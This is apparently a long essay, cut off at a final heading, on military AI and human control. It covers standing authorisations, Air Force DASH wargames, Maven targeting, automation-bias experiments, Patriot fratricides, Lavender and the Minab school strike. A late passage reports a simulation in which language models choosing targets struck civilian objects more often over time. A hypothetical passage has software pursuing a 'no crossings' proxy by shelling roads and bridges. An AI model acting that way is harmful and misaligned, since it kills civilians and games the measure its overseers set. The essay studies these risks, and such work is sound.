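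Jamming is one of the strongest pressures towards autonomy, but armies can respond to it by improving the link to the pilot instead of delegating decisions to the drone. Since 2024 both sides in Ukraine have flown drones that unreel a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range and sometimes breaks, but it lets the pilot see the drone's video and make the decisions until impact.

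### Permissions that widen

Some standing authorisations are carefully prepared. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission before each deployment of a US Navy ship with the Aegis air-defence system. The board then prepares packages of semi-automatic and fully automatic behaviour for the captain to activate. The Harpy's permission also has firm limits. Federico Borsari, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that a person chooses the area and the band of radar frequencies in advance, and the drone can search within them for up to nine hours.

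Each limit becomes a problem, however, when a real target falls just outside it. Suppose the permission on the river covers drones, at night, over the water. A drone gets through at dusk, so the commander extends the hours. Another flies around the end of the sector, so the commander enlarges the area. Then the crews work out that the drones are coming from trucks on the far bank, and they ask to add the trucks. None of these changes is reckless, and each responds to a recent failure. But together they turn a permission for air defence into one that also allows strikes on ground vehicles in another country.

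Evidence that a permission is too wide is harder to find than evidence that it is too narrow. Commanders find out the same night about an attacker that got through, but they may never learn that a truck they destroyed was carrying a family. So they are likely to face steadier pressure to widen permissions than to narrow them. The Aegis practice partly corrects for this because the board starts afresh before every deployment. A border defence has no break between deployments, so someone would have to set a date for the review.

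### Software that proposes the battle

The pressures so far mainly affect the decision to shoot. The US Air Force has been automating higher-level decisions in a series of wargames called DASH. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, its planners divide command and control into 52 choices, and each DASH event addresses one of them. Software teams work for about two weeks in Las Vegas beside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. ExecutiveGov reported that in the first event, the battle managers fought a simulated battle with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software.

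That event, in June 2025, cut the average decision time sevenfold, according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* (2026). The second, a month later, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for a target. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, about as accurately as people, according to the US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Nobody can read about 300 solutions per problem in the middle of a raid, so the choice largely depends on how the software ranks them.

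Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software had written ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to write three, but not all of the software's plans would have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). Some proposed infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

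In the third event, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators had to devise whole courses of action, such as a route for a bomber with its refuelling, jamming and escorts. They typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were viable, according to *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account.

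This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, in a test that the Air Force both ran and reported. The simulation could not fully model weather, so staff introduced it by hand. The human score also seems oddly low for professionals, possibly because they lacked training on some of the systems involved. The second event included Army missile defences, destroyers and satellites, and one battle manager, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, told DefenseScoop of lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. If that explains the low score, the software helps most with the plans that its operators are least able to check.

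In May 2026 the Air Force connected several of these tools at an event called MASH. One tool identified and categorised what the sensors had found, a second matched weapons to it, and a third wrote courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that Captain Adam Sochia said the team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take, though the Air Force was still analysing the data. Connecting the tools affects who decides more than the speed does, because a mistake in the first tool's output can now carry through to the finished plan unless somebody checks between steps.

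John Ohlund, the colonel in charge of the experiments, pointed out that an air battle manager still has no authority to order an attack in space or cyberspace, so the software prepares a menu of options for a commander who does. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a later event, in July 2026, included rules of engagement that changed during the fight and problems with no perfect answer, but the Air Force's account gave no performance figures.

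### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is already used in war. It marks possible targets on satellite and drone images, ranks the aircraft or guns that could strike them, and lets a user order the strike from the same screen, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

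*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives the best-known figure on staffing. Using Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq War cell of more than 2,000. The smaller cell did this in exercises, so the comparison is only a rough guide to wartime performance. Army leaders also hope that units will be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike a target. At that rate, 20 people doing nothing else could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time, or 18 seconds each if four people had to look at every target.

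The 2026 war with Iran showed Maven at full scale. According to CSIS, more than 1,000 targets were struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, puts the total by mid-May at more than 13,000. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were the right ones. Stanley also said that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds", while the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Presumably the slower process involves more people. Former commanders told Task & Purpose that AI had mostly sped up the analysis of when and where to strike.

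Small staffs also make the change harder to undo. A cell of 2,000 includes many people who have found and checked targets by hand, but after ten years with a cell of 20, the army may have hardly anyone left with that experience. If the software then failed, or an enemy corrupted its data, the 20 could not do the work of the 2,000, and their commander would have to choose between trusting the software and striking far fewer targets.

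Not every staff has done this. According to an account published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, one brigade used AI to keep its planning documents consistent and to generate awkward questions about the plan, but the AI "took a back seat" when the staff developed courses of action. The staff saved time and still practiced the work they would have to do themselves if the software failed.

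### From targets to campaigns

Thunderforge is an American project to bring AI into planning at a higher level. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon gave the main contract to Scale AI in March 2025, with software from Anduril and Microsoft, and chose its Indo-Pacific and European commands as the first users. The commands are to use it for "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment", according to Defense One (2025). On the river, that would cover where to put the reserves, which stretch to hold thinly, and some of what a minister needs to know before deciding whether to fight.

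Little is public about how well it works. Indo-Pacific Command planned to use its Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, an exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI advertises a 36% cut in planning time. This sales claim is modest beside the DASH results, perhaps because much of the work in a campaign plan lies in getting people to agree, which software does not speed up much.

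The same ideas are reaching NATO's eastern flank. Stanley's office and European Command are developing what Stanley calls an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative, which would use AI for decision-making and to automate processes. General Donahue, who announced the plan for the flank, earlier led the 18th Airborne Corps and backed its work on Maven.

### What China may be doing

An army can feel pressure to delegate because it fears that a rival already has, even if the rival has not. Public information about Chinese command software is not enough to dispel that fear. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that Georgetown University researchers studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests made since 2022 and found prototypes for piloting uncrewed vehicles, tracking ships, and identifying and striking targets. Such requests are better evidence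 of what an army wants than of what systems it has working.

Two news reports describe software that comes closer to command, though neither shows it commanding real forces. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* described an "AI commander" at a Chinese military college that directed all the forces on its side in simulated wars, but only in the laboratory. In 2025 Reuters reported a claim by researchers in Xi'an that their system, built on the DeepSeek language model, could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners.

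The Georgetown researchers suggest that one motive is the Chinese leadership's distrust of its own officers. It has purged more than half of the top ranks since 2022. A leader who distrusts generals may prefer software, but the Communist Party also insists on absolute command of the army and may not want to share that command with a machine.

### What the Pentagon has ordered

In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a January 2026 Pentagon memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He orders seven projects. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which covers most of the levels between a whole operation and a single shot. Swarm Forge looks for new ways of fighting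 with AI, and Stanley describes it as a "semi-autonomous" swarm programme.

The memo's public text neither authorizes any machine to use force nor reserves any decision for a person. The memo also has a classified annex. Its main effect is on incentives. Project leaders must report every month on how fast they are deploying AI, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. A new board can waive any requirement not in statute. The Pentagon's special review of autonomous weapons is required by department policy, not statute, and the memo does not exempt it from the board's power.

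The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in September 2026, would be the US military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Despite its name, it would take its authority from other people, by bringing the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes a mission of building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which does not specify who would authorise their use. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027. It needs legislation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress passes none.

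In the long run, the command may matter more for the careers it creates. The memo directs the services to set up career fields for robotics. In ten years, many officers' promotions could depend on uncrewed systems, and few of those officers would have much reason to argue for less autonomy.

### How one step leads to the next

In the river example, the pressures might combine over time. In the first year, officers approve drones in batches and reject almost none, which becomes the argument for approving them in advance. The standing authorisation frees forty of the fifty operators, and the army posts them elsewhere because it is short of people.

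In the third year, headquarters brings in software to decide where to place the guns. The software can predict what an automatic gun will do better than it can predict a crew, so its plans work best with automatic guns, and the brigade buys more of them. The software soon proposes new positions every few hours. The staff cannot study each proposal, so the general approves a weekly plan and lets the software adjust it. Nobody ever proposed putting a machine in charge of the river, but by the fifth year the general sets the aim and the limits, and the machines do most of the rest.

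A commander who disliked batch approval could stop using it in the first year. To stop in the fifth year, he or she would have to find forty operators, crews for the guns, and planners who still knew how to place them, perhaps during a war. It would be much easier to interrupt the process early, with longer-range sensors, more operators, or regular drills in which people run the defence by hand. A bad accident might also interrupt it. If the guns shot down an airliner, the government would probably suspend automatic fire, at least for a while.

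### Is the drift inevitable?

Feldman and colleagues argue that AI in the chain from sensor to weapon will lead "inevitably" to a fully automated system unless a treaty prevents it. Each success creates pressure for more AI assistance, until the person only supervises, and finally only watches over a kill switch. Borsari expects slower and patchier change, because batteries and onboard computers limit what autonomous weapons can do, armed forces need years to work out how to use them, and states have reason to fear unwanted escalation. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* goes further and treats the development as a choice that law and policy can shape.

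Armed forces have given up autonomous weapons before. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly far beyond the horizon and search for a ship by itself. The Navy retired it in the 1990s without firing it in combat. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) links this partly to officers' doubts about sending a missile to search waters where it might find the wrong ship.

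Britain's Brimstone missile is an even clearer case. The original version could search an area for armoured vehicles with its own radar. British rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to choose the target, so in 2008 the Royal Air Force added laser guidance that let a person mark it. But in 2022 Britain sent Ukraine the older version to use against Russian armour.

Partly withdrawing a system's autonomy can also fail. In March 2003, during the Iraq War, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Commanders then ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Ten days later, Scharre writes, a crew responding to a false missile alarm made its launchers ready while the system was still in automatic mode, and the system shot down a US Navy jet, killing the pilot.

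A supplier can also refuse. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. CSIS reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic is challenging in court, and reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google. The refusal delayed the Pentagon, because replacing a model on classified networks is slow, but the Pentagon could turn to other companies.

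These cases show that autonomy does not always increase, but they are less reassuring about a border with Russia, because militaries seem to restrain autonomy most readily when they feel less threatened. The Navy gave up its missile after the Soviet fleet had ceased to be a threat, and the Royal Air Force changed Brimstone for a war against an enemy with no tanks. Five of NATO's eastern members gave up anti-personnel mines in calmer years and left the ban once they felt threatened again.

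The argument that machines will inevitably take over is much stronger for some decisions than for others. A gun crew facing fifty drones has only seconds. A general deciding whether to move the reserve usually has hours, and a government deciding whether to strike across the border may have days. If machines take over these slower decisions too, it will be because staffs have become too small, or too used to the software, to make them without it.

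## Do the people who remain actually decide?

An officer who approves a machine's proposal has made a real decision only if the officer could also have rejected it. To do that, the officer needs time to think about the case, some information that does not come from the machine that made the proposal, the competence to recognise a bad proposal, and the authority to refuse it. Officers have little of that authority if their superiors punish them for refusing, even when the system has a "reject" button.

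Having plenty of one of these does not make up for lacking another. Suppose a crew member on the river border has an hour to study a blurred picture that software has labelled "armoured vehicle". The hour helps little if they have no second picture, no patrol report and nobody to call.

Scholars of human control use similar lists. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) says the person in the loop must be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong, and answer for the outcome. Answering for the outcome is a poor test of whether somebody decided, because an army can hold an officer responsible for a choice the officer had no real chance to make.

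### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Psychologists call the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had seven or ten seconds to say whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, a "team member" then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described this adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

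Participants who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

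But changing an answer is not always a mistake. Before the test, participants got an average of 2.65 practice aircraft out of five right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Somebody who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who defers to a machine than about how much harm the deference does.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft was enough to check the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the civilians. The gap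 remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in AI. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, which is roughly what a commander would want.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret. The paper says the analysis covers advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, yet the 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. If the analysis included all those rounds, the 45% includes people who had no reason to change their answer because it was already right and the AI agreed with it.

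The result for wrong advice is encouraging, but it doesn't show that West Point's training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the civilians, and were already much better at the task. They also judged only ten aircraft each, in a survey with a median length of 12 minutes and no lives at stake. Their adviser was wrong about half the time. Targeting software would presumably be right far more often, and an operator who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has good reason to stop checking. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

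Experienced operators can fail even when they have the means to check. In the 1990s the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put 25 professional pilots in a flight simulator and gave them a false automated warning of an engine fire, while the other instruments looked normal. Every pilot who dealt with the warning shut down the engine. About two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire, though there had been none. These pilots had independent information and the competence and authority to act on it. The four requirements therefore make a real decision possible but do not guarantee it.

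Some remedies have worked in part. In experiments published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors of this kind when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy. In a related experiment, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a wrong prompt, but no better at noticing problems that the machine had failed to flag, which on a border might include a raiding party. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. The West Point experiment could not measure missed problems, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

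Kahn and colleagues call their experiment the first direct evidence of this kind from a military population, but the participants were cadets, who are not yet officers. The public evidence on serving officers is mostly surveys of their attitudes. The main evidence on their behaviour comes from accidents and wars.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003, and both cases are unusually well documented. The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the first, the loss of a Tornado, in 2004. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the jet was descending towards the battery and its flight met the computer's very broad criteria for such a missile. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an incoming missile on their screen.

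The crew had few ways to check this. The system sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but the Tornado did not respond, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery had not received all of its communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider air traffic that a headquarters would have seen. They had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that they were fully trained, but that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

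The crew had full authority to hold fire. But they had little time and hardly any independent information, and nobody had prepared them to doubt what the screen showed. They believed a missile was heading for them. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

In the second case, the crew that readied its launchers after a false alarm apparently did not mean to fire yet. The last human action before the shot was a real decision, but it was a decision to ready the launchers rather than to fire them.

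The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that the system ran largely automatically and that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". It recommended that operators be more involved and have more control. Horowitz and Kahn likewise describe interacting human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made the first error and a habit of defaulting to automatic settings meant that nobody stopped it.

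Trusting the machine less can also lead people to the wrong decision. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of too little trust, because the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending.

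### Lavender

Analysts who compile target lists in an office are under less immediate pressure than the Patriot and *Vincennes* crews, who believed they were under attack, but they may still spend little time on each decision. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. By these accounts, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% correct, and then let staff adopt the lists without examining why each person had been marked. If 10% of the full list was also wrong, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

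The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that attacking it is lawful.

No published official inquiry has settled which account is right, and outside researchers disagree. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that in both Israel and the United States a person formally approves each target, but the approval does not work as designed. It relies largely on press investigations and on legal scholars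 who draw on the same investigations.

If the six officers were right, an analyst with 20 seconds and a name had too little time and information to decide much. But this would not be automation bias in the usual sense, since nobody had been lulled into trusting the machine. Commanders knew roughly how often the list was wrong and decided that this was good enough. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, blaming the senior officers who wrote the procedures if those procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Whoever chose the cut-off score, presumably with time to think and the authority to choose otherwise, made a real decision about Gaza but did not decide about any individual on the list.

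### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 dead, including 123 children. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

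The American government has said much less. The Pentagon investigated but had still not released its findings in late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026). Officials openly say they used AI in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Cooper and the Pentagon's AI chief on how the Maven targeting software sifted data and proposed ways to attack. Officials also insist that commanders decide whether to strike. The Pentagon has published nothing on what Maven did in the case of the school.

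Everything else comes from press reports, which rely mostly on unnamed officials. The reports agree that American records still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the entry.

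The accounts disagree about how much AI contributed. Küsters and Conradie wrote in April that it looked increasingly certain Claude, the language model built into Maven, had identified the school as a target. That now looks doubtful. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, though it works with Maven to identify points of interest. Albergotti's (2026) sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the people who compile and update target lists, and thought an AI would have been less likely to overlook the school. But according to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much.

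These accounts are compatible. People left a wrong label in a database, Maven passed it on in a list of recommendations, and people approved the list.

Of the four requirements, independent information was most clearly missing. Maven's recommendation apparently depended on the same records a reviewer would have consulted, so even a careful officer who compared them would have found that they matched. Other sources would have helped. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers would normally recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but that without older pictures for comparison they would have had little reason to doubt this one.

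It is harder to judge how much time the reviewers had. A day or two is plenty of time to review one building, but no public account gives the number of targets each reviewer had to cover, and American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators' windows for review are "exceedingly small".

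Most of the people best qualified to raise doubts were gone. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026), and Bloomberg's sources said that no specialist in civilian harm assessed the site before the strike. Under American doctrine, a separate check of the intelligence behind a target is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested one.

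A lack of authority seems to have been the smallest of the problems. Military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have been taken off the list, and no published account describes an officer who objected and was overruled. But the four requirements can fail separately, so an army could truthfully say that its officers were free to refuse every target in Iran even if another requirement was not met.

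Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. This might work well, because software can compare old and new satellite pictures of thousands of sites, which a staff of nine could not. But Maven still cannot correct the underlying database. Its warnings also appear on the same screen as its recommendations, and an analyst who trusts the screen may take the absence of a warning as proof that a target is sound.

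One terrible strike among 13,000 targets does not show how often the process fails, and nobody has published an error rate for this campaign or for a comparable one without AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anybody checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. An army that does not check cannot know whether its officers' approvals are preventing any mistakes.

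### Approving a plan instead of a target

People could have judged every target in Iran correctly without anybody deciding whether destroying the whole list would end the war. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told the White House that the list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein said that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and that targeting systems do not address whether more strikes will bring strategic success.

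Some people would therefore prefer to move human control to a higher level. On the river border, a general might approve one plan a week, written by software, that sets out where the guns go, what they may shoot at and which 200 sites on the near bank to strike if the enemy gains a foothold there. The general would make one decision instead of hundreds and could spend a day on it.

There is a good case that this is better control. A day gives the general time to consult lawyers and allies and to reconsider, which the Patriot crew did not have. A general can weigh things that a gun crew cannot see, such as whether a strike near the border will look like the start of an offensive. If the general decides to spare the town, the order binds every gun at once, even at three in the morning, when a frightened crew might have fired. Generals have never approved each shot. They give orders and trust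 subordinates to carry them out, and most people regard that as command.

The comparison with subordinates is weak in one respect, however, because each person in a human chain of command has a chance to notice what the plan left out. A captain who is ordered to shell a building and sees children in the yard can hold fire and call headquarters. Machines might do some of this, but only for things somebody has taught them to detect. With fewer people below, the general has to anticipate more of these problems before approving the plan.

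Much more can also go unnoticed in a plan than in a single target. Suppose each of the 200 strikes has a 1% chance of resting on a wrong label, like the one at Minab, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong label in the plan is then 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the general works on nothing but the plan for eight hours, there are 2.4 minutes for each strike and no time left for the guns or the reserve. Spot checks would not help much. If two of the 200 labels are wrong and the staff investigates ten at random, it has only about a 10% chance of finding a wrong one.

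The four requirements also become harder to meet in less obvious ways. To disagree competently with a plan, a general needs some idea of what a better one would look like, which usually means that a staff has worked one out. Authority to refuse also depends on having an alternative, because a general who rejects the only plan available on Sunday night may have nothing to give the troops on Monday. Information is a problem because the software that writes the plan will probably also supply the maps, forecasts and loss estimates that the general uses to judge it. Public pressure may be a weak safeguard. When Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, unease centred on machines that kill with no human control, and a general's signature on the plan might be enough to end that worry.

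Approving a plan can give a general real control over what it states openly, such as its aim, limits and priorities. A general can understand "do not fire across the river", disagree with it and change it. But approval gives the general almost no real control over what the plan assumes, including what each of the 200 sites actually is. If nobody at a lower level checks the sites, the general's day of thought does not replace that check.

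Most of this is argument, because there is hardly any direct evidence. The US Air Force's DASH trials compared plans by software with plans by people, but the published results do not show how often an operator caught a bad plan. In the simulations that Küsters and Conradie describe, language models handled international crises without an officer to accept or reject their advice. No published experiment appears to have tested how many experienced commanders would find a serious flaw planted in an AI-written campaign plan.

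Real campaigns are a poor substitute for such an experiment because it is hard to tell whether a general's plan failed because it was bad or because of the weather, the enemy or bad luck. A Patriot crew that hits a friendly jet, by contrast, learns of it within hours. Armies could record how often commanders change the plan that the software ranks first, but the record would be ambiguous. If a general accepts forty weekly plans in a row without a change, the software may be excellent, or the general may have stopped reading the plans.

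## What could go better or worse if a machine held the border?

Suppose the government on the near bank of the river hands the defence of its border to machines. Ministers set the aim, a general approves the limits, and the machines watch, shoot, move the guns and revise the plan. Some things would probably go better than they do with soldiers.

### The case for delegation

The plainest argument for having a machine hold the border is that fewer soldiers would die. People who guard a contested border patrol mined ground and sleep within range of mortars, and in an invasion the soldiers in forward garrisons often die delaying the enemy. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue for much stricter rules on autonomous weapons, but they accept that a machine patrolling a border may protect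 soldiers.

Machines also don't get bored. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines by having volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. A sensor works the same way after thousands of hours as it did at the start. A machine with standing orders can also respond without a general having to believe a warning first. The defences around Gaza failed in October 2023 partly because commanders didn't believe the warnings they had.

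The attraction is greater for a small state. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and Russia has more than 140 million. Estonia cannot match Russia in soldiers, but it might buy or build many machines. Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that defensive autonomous weapons are likely to cost less than offensive ones, because they do not need to move and their designers know the ground, so defenders could field more of them. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* calls fully autonomous weapons "necessary" for an American defence of Taiwan, where jamming may make communication impossible.

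Delegation might also deter attacks. An attacker who hopes to seize a town before ministers can confer is less likely to succeed if the defence starts without them, and cannot count on a prime minister losing the nerve to respond. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible precisely because they reduce human control.

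Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could use force with more restraint than soldiers do. A soldier who waits to be sure that a stranger is hostile may die, but an army that tells a robot to wait risks only the robot. The army can therefore order the robot to hold fire until somebody has shot at it, which is a hard order to give a young soldier. Robots also don't take revenge. Arkin pointed to a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians.

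Some evidence suggests that leaders also retaliate less when they lose a machine rather than people. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it would have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players in wargames also retaliated less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of an aircraft with a crew.

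Arkin's argument is strongest when the machines are cheap and plentiful. If Estonia spent most of its defence budget on 200 guns, its generals might set them to shoot early for fear of losing them all in the first minute.

### What "no crossings" leaves out

A government wants to keep an enemy army out, but it has to instruct the machine in terms of something measurable, and "no crossings" looks like a good substitute. Suppose that for two years nearly everyone who crosses the river at night is a smuggler or a scout, so the software's record looks excellent. Then the neighbouring government collapses, and 3,000 people walk to the ford in one night, some of them soldiers who have thrown away their rifles. The instruction applies to all of them, and nobody had noticed it was wrong because it had worked until then.

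A bad instruction to a single gun can do damage only within the gun's range. Software in charge of the whole sector has more ways to reduce crossings. It could propose shelling the road that leads to the ford, or destroying a bridge that the army would need for its own counterattack. If crossings then fell, the software would count the strikes as a success and propose more.

A ceasefire would also be harder to pass on to machines than to soldiers, who understand roughly what it is for. Someone has to translate it for the machines and decide whether an ambulance may cross, or four men with a stretcher. Machines cut off by jamming won't receive the new instructions at all. People can fail in the same way. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting on a Philippine island until 1974 because he had no order to stop, and his old commander had to fly in and give him one.

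Armies can write better instructions that list exceptions for surrender, medical vehicles and people on foot, set an expiry date, and require the machine to refer uncertain cases to a person. Language models make this more plausible than it was a few years ago, since they can follow an instruction like "keep the army out but let civilians through" without a list of every case. But once the enemy knows about the exception for civilians, it will hide soldiers among the refugees. It will also jam the link that the machine uses to refer cases.

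It is also unclear whether a model would keep to such an instruction for a whole winter. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts in which language models chose targets for the warring states. All three models struck civilian objects, with Llama 3.1 doing so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 2.5 0.9 times. Drinkall also scored each strike by the civilian deaths it was likely to cause, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These were older, general-purpose models not adapted for military use, but the rise is still a concern for border defence, which continues long after the early turns.

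### An enemy who learns the rules

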